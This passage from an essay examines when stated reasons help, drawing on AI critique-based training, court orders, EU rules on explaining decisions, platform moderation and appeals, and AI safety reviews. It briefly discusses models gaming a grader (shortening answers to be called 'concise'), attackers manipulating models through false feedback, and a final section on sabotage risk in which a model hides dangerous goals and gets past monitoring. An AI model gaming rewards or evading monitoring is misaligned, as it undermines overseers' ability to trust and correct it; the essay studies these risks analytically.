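Neither experiment tested reasons that an overseer gave after seeing an answer. Both suggest, though, that the same reward can teach a model different things depending on how developers describe the situation. For example, if a grader approves an unusually blunt message because the user asked for bluntness, a model trained without that information may become blunt with everyone.

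### People who get reasons and judges who don't

Reasons help people partly by persuading them. *Giving Reasons as a Means to Enhance Compliance with Legal Norms* (Lewinsohn-Zamir, Zamir and Katz, 2022) reports questionnaire experiments in which people were more inclined to obey a law if they read a good reason for it. Questionable reasons might make people less inclined to obey than no reason at all. Participants only said what they would do in imagined situations, so real obedience may differ.

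Training adjusts a model whether or not the reason is convincing, so a bad reason may do more damage to a model than to a person, who can reject it. For example, a model may become ruder if a grader writes that polite answers are dishonest, a criticism that a person would probably dismiss.

Reasons also help people work out what a decision covers. In 2025, American judges had to do this without much help, because the Supreme Court issued a series of emergency orders with little or no explanation. In April, Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, barred the government from deporting people to countries other than their own unless they could first object that they might be tortured there. In May, he found that the government had violated this order by putting a group of men on a flight to South Sudan, and he ordered it to let the men raise their fears.

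On June 23 the Supreme Court suspended the April order without giving a reason. Murphy concluded that his May order still applied, as one of the dissenting justices had written. On July 3 the Court told him that it didn't, because a judge can't enforce an order that the Court has suspended. Justice Elena Kagan had voted against the suspension but agreed with the Court this time. Either a sentence of explanation in June or a verdict that listed both orders would probably have prevented the confusion.

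A short reason can also leave unclear what it covers. In an April 2025 emergency order, the Supreme Court briefly explained that challenges to some cancelled education grants probably belonged in a special court for money claims against the government. Another Massachusetts judge, William Young, later ruled for researchers who had lost health grants. The Supreme Court blocked much of that ruling in August, and Justice Neil Gorsuch scolded lower courts for defying its decisions. Young apologized, saying he hadn't understood that he had to treat the April order as precedent. But the justices themselves disagreed about what the April reason covered. Four thought it applied to the whole case, four to none of it, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett to part of it.

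Unlike Murphy, a model can't read a dissent or wait for a clarification. But Murphy had only one unexplained order to interpret, while a model may train on 100,000 verdicts. If annotators reject blunt messages except when users ask for bluntness, enough examples of both kinds will show the pattern without anybody stating it. This fits Ye and Benton's results, in which explanations mainly reduced the number of judgments the expert had to make. Reasons should matter most where verdicts are scarce, or where two explanations fit nearly all the verdicts equally well.

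### Bad critics, pleased critics and expensive critics

A model that learns to follow critiques may also follow wrong ones. Tayal and colleagues warn that keeping the critique in the training text makes this more likely. They add that an attacker could manipulate a model through false feedback, a particular danger for a developer who collects comments from the public.

In mathematics, checking the final answer limits the damage a bad critique can do. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only about 60 percent of the wrong solutions, but a revision that followed a bad critique to a wrong answer would still score zero. A message to a grieving user has no final answer to check. If a critic says the message needs more practical advice and then scores the revision that adds it, both the critique and the score may be wrong.

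Models can also learn to write whatever the grader rates well. Luo and colleagues found that their method became unstable when the favourable comments praised short answers. The model wrote short answers to be called "concise", the grader called them concise, and the next round of training made the answers shorter still. The researchers stopped this by removing comments about length. The answers then grew longer over time, as they often do when models learn mathematics from scores.

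Written feedback may still be harder to exploit than scores. In the same experiments, the model trained on scores kept getting higher marks from the grader than the model trained on comments, although it wasn't better at mathematics. Apparently it had learned something about what the grader rewards. The shrinking answers show that comments don't remove this problem, but a developer can at least read the comments and find the word that made the answers shrink.

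The last difficulty is the extra computing that critiques require. Critique-GRPO used only 2 to 6.5 percent more computing time than training on scores, but that doesn't include running GPT-4o to write the critiques. Critiques of about 2,100 tokens (words or parts of words) led to slightly lower test scores than those of about 700. Even casual comments can be useful. When Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano imitate ordinary users, with remarks such as "That looks right to me", the model being trained rose from 27.0 to 32.8 percent on the mathematics tests. With comments in the style of a professional reviewer, it reached 35.3 percent. Real users may be less reliable than an AI model imitating them.

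Human experts cost much more, but their explanations could still save money. Suppose an editor can read and score a short story in 5 minutes, or read, score and explain the score in 20. Scoring 100,000 stories would take about 8,300 hours. If explanations let the developer use a twentieth as many stories, as in Ye and Benton's cheapest version, the editor would need about 1,700 hours, and the model would get about 80 percent of the improvement. For a task with automatic checks, such as sorting a list, verdicts cost almost nothing, so the same explanations would be hard to justify.

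## Do stated reasons help people challenge and audit AI decisions?

Someone who wants to overturn a decision about themselves usually has only one verdict, so they need to know which rule the decision-maker relied on, which facts it used and what would have changed the outcome. A model in training may learn the pattern from thousands of verdicts without any explanation.

Suppose an automated system removes a woman's advertisement for a second-hand pram from an online marketplace. If the notice just reads "Removed", she can't tell whether the problem was the pram, the price or her account. A boilerplate reason that would fit almost any case, such as "This listing violates our terms of service", doesn't help either, because the terms may contain hundreds of rules and she still can't tell which one she broke.

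Suppose instead the notice says that the marketplace bans recalled products, that the label in her third photo reads X200, and that the manufacturer has recalled the X200 but not the X210. She checks the pram, finds it is an X210 and sends a sharper photo. Because the notice gave a specific reason, she could show that it was wrong.

Most of the law on this subject concerns decisions that AI systems make about people, not oversight signals, but the people affected need much the same information in both cases. If an overseer blocks a user's agent, the user also needs to know which rule and which facts led to the refusal.

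### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what this means in a case described in its *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated system run by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as too low. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not explaining the assessment. The court that had to enforce this ruling didn't know what the company should do in practice, so it asked the Court of Justice.

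The Court answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data it used and how. It could also be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Most customers could not interpret a formula with 300 weights, but they could check "you would have passed with one missed payment instead of two" against their bank statements.

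The words "actually applied" require a faithful reason, so a company can't comply by describing a sensible method that it didn't use. It also can't refuse to explain merely by citing trade secrets. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The customer may therefore have to trust someone else's reading of the explanation, as with a log that only auditors read.

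Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives another right to an explanation to people affected by certain decisions based on "high-risk" AI systems. These include many of the systems used in hiring, education and access to public benefits. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken" (quoted in Brandes 2026, *Record Sufficiency*).

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026 the EU published a law that postponed parts of the AI Act, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026 and that Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the rules for classifying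 the systems that Article 86 covers as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A rejected job applicant who asks for an explanation now may be told that no hiring system legally counts as high-risk yet.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a social network, marketplace or similar service that restricts a user's content or account to give the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must cover the facts, the rule, why the content breaks it, any use of automation and how to appeal. Online platforms must also send a version without personal data to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026, according to Brandes. Most of the decisions behind these statements probably involve little human judgment. *Trading nuance for scale?* examined 439 million statements and found that platforms enforced the vast majority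 of the decisions automatically.

### What platforms wrote

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) studied the database soon after it opened. Platforms cited their own terms rather than a law in 99.8 percent of statements. The database's form has a compulsory field for the facts behind each decision, but Google Shopping entered the same paragraph there in 99.5 percent of its statements, writing that Google considers information such as product data and the merchant's history. In 98.5 percent of its statements, TikTok wrote only that the decision followed an investigation on its own initiative. Facebook and Instagram used one sentence for content and another for accounts, stating only that the content or account had violated the terms of use.

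Kaushal and colleagues point out that such text may not let users identify what was wrong with their content or build a good case for an appeal. But some platforms were more helpful in other fields. Google Shopping gave "promotional overlay on image" as the ground for 37 percent of its decisions under its terms, so a merchant can look for a banner across the photo. AliExpress gave much more detailed explanations, for example that a product looked too much like a particular brand's logo, but wrote most of them in Chinese.

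Brandes looked more closely at 25 recent statements, each from a different platform. In 18 of them, the platform gave no written explanation of why the item fell under the rule. On a stricter reading, 24 lacked one. The exception explained that a browser extension had requested two permissions it didn't use, and named them. Another platform told a host they could offer short stays again after updating their registration details, which at least explained what would change the outcome. A third wrote "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts.

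None of the 25 statements named a way to challenge the decision, but the form has no field for one, and the notice sent to the user must include it. Users can usually see their own post, whereas the database leaves it out to protect their privacy. The pram seller could therefore learn more from a vague notice than a researcher could from the same words in the database. Brandes's sample is also very small, 23 of the statements came from one day, and a language model did the first grading.

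Even so, the pattern fits what happened after *Batson*, when prosecutors were legally required to give reasons and gave many that nobody could usefully test. As Brandes notes, people can be made to fill in a required field without answering the question.

The form may be part of the problem. Each statement must use one of 17 categories, most of which name a harm, such as violence or fraud. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) show in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the catch-all category, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", includes nudity, age restrictions and prohibited goods, which other categories also cover. A platform that removes a banned product can therefore correctly choose either the specific category or the catch-all. No specific category fits when a platform closes a shop because the seller didn't verify their identity.

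To test whether this confusion would affect someone with nothing to hide, Ranucci and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort passages from the terms of 31 services into the 17 categories. It chose the catch-all most often, in 1,330 of 6,225 assignments. But a human reader who checked a sample agreed with only 12 percent of its catch-all choices, so the overlap in the form itself is better evidence of the confusion. A developer who gives graders a menu of reasons should still expect many to pick "other" if the menu doesn't list the fault they found.

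### What auditors learned from the database

The statements have been more useful for auditing the platforms than for explaining individual decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyzed all 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted in the second half of 2025. The platforms must also publish reports with totals for the same period, which should roughly match the statements. The table compares the two sources' counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms.

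| Platform | In the public database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

X reported 388,095 actions in response to notices of illegal content, but the database contained no statements matching them. X also marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, although it often made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X typically took about a month to submit a statement, although the law requires submission "without undue delay".

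Trujillo and colleagues found all this by comparing dates, counts and tick-boxes. They didn't need to read the platforms' 630 million explanations, which would have been impractical. This partly supports the case for bare verdicts. Auditors with millions of verdicts and a second source to compare can learn a good deal if each verdict comes with a date, a category and a note of who made it.

But these comparisons can't show whether the platform should have removed a particular post. An auditor needs the post and the rule to judge that. In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) criticize the database for lacking key data of this kind and conclude that it falls short of its objectives, which include letting outsiders scrutinize moderation decisions.

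### Appeals with and without the evidence

People can appeal successfully even when the explanation they receive is boilerplate. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and that platforms reversed 30 percent of them. This suggests that appeals correct many mistakes even when the first explanation was poor. The share of all decisions that were wrong may differ from 30 percent, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

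We don't know how many more mistakes better reasons would have corrected, because the available figures come from platforms and appeal bodies that didn't test this. A platform could test it by giving half of its users a specific reason and the other half the standard text, then comparing how many in each group appeal and how many win.

Users who lose can take their case to an independent appeal body. One of the largest, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms. When a user complains, it asks the platform for the content and judges whether the platform followed its own policies. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it reviewed the content in 2,907 cases in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59 percent.

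In another 7,378 cases, or 72 percent of its decisions, the Centre decided for the user by default because the platform didn't send the content. The problem is worst for people who have lost their accounts. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but the Centre received what it needed to review fewer than 150. A user who wins by default still doesn't know whether the platform was right, and the platform doesn't have to restore the account, because the Centre's decisions aren't binding.

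Platforms sometimes explain at length why they won't take part. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper from the appeal bodies, prints several such replies. One runs to about 200 words, with headings for the violation and the reason for enforcement. In it, the platform says that the account engaged in impersonation, which it forbids, and that the law doesn't cover the dispute because it concerns behaviour and not content. The platform doesn't say whom the user impersonated or how.

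The appeal bodies accept that some disputes about behaviour, such as spreading malware, fall outside the law. But impersonation normally involves a name, a picture or a post, and they can't tell from the reply whether this case was different. They want platforms to send the original content, the time of the decision, the grounds for it and any context the user saw. For a disputed comment, this would include the rest of the conversation and the video people were commenting on. The appeal bodies have a financial interest in accepting more cases, since platforms pay for the proceedings, but a comment seems hard to judge fairly without reading what it replied to.

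People who challenge a decision can also help correct it by giving their own reasons. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, describe how an appeal body sends the user's explanation to the platform before ruling. At User Rights, a German appeal body where two of them work, 35.8 percent of completed cases ended because the platform then reversed its decision. At a smaller body, the figure was 10 percent. A user who has to guess why the platform objected will presumably write a weaker explanation. The pram seller, for example, won't send a photo of the label if she assumes her price was too high.

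Eder and colleagues also found that platforms don't always correct a decision when someone has a good case against it. TikTok eventually followed nearly 90 percent of User Rights' recommendations, while Meta's platforms followed about 13 percent.

### When juries don't explain

If people can challenge decisions without being given good reasons, perhaps something else can substitute for them. The European Court of Human Rights considered this question in two Belgian murder cases, both decided by juries that gave no explanation.

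In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Richard Taxquet's trial for helping to murder the politician André Cools had been unfair. The jury that convicted him answered 32 questions about eight defendants, but only four concerned him, and those used the same general wording as the questions about the others. He therefore couldn't tell which evidence had persuaded the jurors or what part they thought he had played in the killing.

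In Taxquet v. Belgium, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that juries may give no reasons, because guidance from the judge, precise questions to the jury and a right of appeal can make up for their absence. But the questions about Taxquet were too vague, and he had no proper appeal on the facts.

In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), the main dispute was whether Geneviève Lhermitte was criminally responsible for killing her five children. Three psychiatrists changed their earlier opinion and concluded that she hadn't been able to control her actions, but the jury convicted her without explaining why it disagreed. By ten votes to seven, the Court found that the safeguards at her trial had been enough to make it fair. Both sides had argued about her mental state in open court, the jury had answered a clear question about her responsibility, and the judgment on her sentence gave reasons,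 which mentioned her determination and composure.

Lhermitte therefore knew what the jury had decided, but not what it found wrong with the psychiatrists' conclusion. The answer to a precise question reveals the reason for a verdict only if there is little room for disagreement about how to answer it. If the marketplace's system checks only whether the model number is on the recall list, the pram seller learns nearly everything about the reason from a "yes". A grader could similarly answer "Did the reply give a dose?" and "Did it ask the patient's age?", and the answers would explain a low score without a written reason. This wouldn't work for a condolence message, because people could disagree about "Was it kind?" as much as about the score.

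### Accepting a decision and correcting it

Organizations often want reasons to be given so that people will accept a decision, which is different from helping them find mistakes in it. In 2011 Dan Simon and Nicholas Scurich asked about 700 people to rate the way judges had decided several cases. People who liked the outcome gave high ratings whatever the reasons. People who disliked it paid more attention to the reasons, and preferred a decision with no reason to one with a single curt reason.

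Perhaps a curt reason makes people feel the judge brushed them off, while silence lets them imagine the judge thought hard about the case. The curt notice about the X200 pram may well annoy the seller, but it also lets her get her listing back. A developer who only wanted fewer complaints might overlook this benefit and conclude that overseers should explain at length or not at all.

Empty reasons can persuade people too. In an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, a stranger asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the stranger had five pages, 60 percent agreed if given no reason, and 93 percent agreed if the stranger added "because I have to make copies". With 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference, so people seem to examine reasons more carefully when they have more to lose.

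A developer therefore can't judge explanations by how many people complain. If complaints fall after a platform starts to explain its decisions, users may have learned that the decisions were right, or a friendly explanation may have persuaded people with good cases to give up. To tell these apart, the platform could recheck a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. If the share of mistakes in that sample has risen, the explanations are making people more willing to accept bad decisions.

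### Do explanations help reviewers catch mistakes?

Explanations can also make reviewers too trusting of an AI system's verdicts. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

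Sunnie Kim and colleagues found something similar with a language model in 2025. When 308 people answered questions with definite answers, explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions gave them a reason to be suspicious that they wouldn't get from a wrong answer in fluent, consistent prose.

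Explanations can raise a reviewer's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI grader passes or fails 100 answers and gets 80 right. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 64 of the right verdicts and catches 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so 76 verdicts are right after the review. With explanations, the reviewer accepts 76 of the right verdicts but catches only 6 of the wrong ones, so 82 are right after the review. However, the reviewer now misses 14 of the grader's mistakes instead of 8, so the explanations are harmful if the developer hired the reviewer to find those mistakes.

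Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI. They had people solve mazes with an AI system that sometimes gave the wrong exit. On difficult mazes, an explanation that made the answer easy to check helped, because checking took much less effort than solving the maze alone. The notice about the pram is also easy to check, since anybody can compare a label with a recall list. A paragraph about why a message "shows empathy" is much harder to check.

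Making reviewers think before they read the AI system's advice also helps. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that several ways of doing this, such as making people decide first, reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. But people liked these designs less. As with judges' decisions, what people find acceptable can be a poor guide to what corrects mistakes.

Explanations of what is wrong with an answer have a better record than explanations of why it is right. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when given AI-written critiques. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. People working with the model reported fewer invented bugs than the model did alone.

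In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story. The human judges couldn't read the story, but the models could quote from it. The judges picked the correct answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. They did less well when only one model argued than when two did. This suggests giving an auditor the best case against a grader's verdict along with the grader's reasons.

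No explanation will expose every kind of error. Brandes illustrates this with two invented records, both faulty. In the first, an automated system marks a change to a medical trial's public entry as important under a rule that covers only changes made after the trial began. The record gives the correct start date, which is later than the change, so a reader who applies the rule can see the mistake. In the second, an overseer has settled a disputed label on a piece of training data. The record omits a dissenting vote and lists the decision as unanimous. A reader can't see the error from the record alone, and an auditor would have to compare it with the annotation software's own log. An overseer's auditors therefore need some records that the overseer didn't write, as did the lawyers who uncovered the pretext for the census question.

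### Agreeing with a verdict but not its grounds

Reasons can also let an auditor agree with a decision while rejecting part of the argument for it. In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. Anthropic didn't consider these general points sufficient, so it also examined the most likely routes to serious harm one at a time.

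METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the report. It agreed with the overall risk assessment but raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence, as did an Anthropic team whose job is to challenge the company's safety claims. If Anthropic had published only the words "very low risk", METR could have said whether it agreed, but it would have had to build its own argument to show where its reasoning differed from Anthropic's.

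A reviewer can reject one of the grounds for a verdict and still accept the verdict. As a simplified example, suppose a model could cause serious harm only if it had dangerous goals, could hide them and got past the developer's monitoring. The developer puts the chance of each at 10 percent. If the three are independent, the overall risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who distrusts the evidence about the model's goals might raise the chance of dangerous goals to 50 percent, which makes the overall risk 5 in 1,000. If the developer's limit for release is 1 in 100, the reviewer can still approve the release.

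The reviewer may also notice that the chances aren't independent. A model that has dangerous goals and can hide them is probably better than most at getting past monitoring. If its chance of doing so is 60 percent, the risk becomes 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 3 in 100, and the reviewer should refuse. The developer's three figures would have looked reassuring separately, but the developer was wrong to multiply them as if they were independent. A reviewer who saw only the final "1 in 1,000" couldn't have found that mistake.

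Unlike a court applying the Chenery rule, a safety reviewer can accept a decision on grounds its maker never gave, because a model can be safe to release even if its developer argued for it badly. But the reviewer should record which grounds they accepted. If they approved a model mainly because it was too weak to carry out sabotage, their approval is little evidence that a more capable successor is safe, even if the developer reaches the same verdict in its next report.
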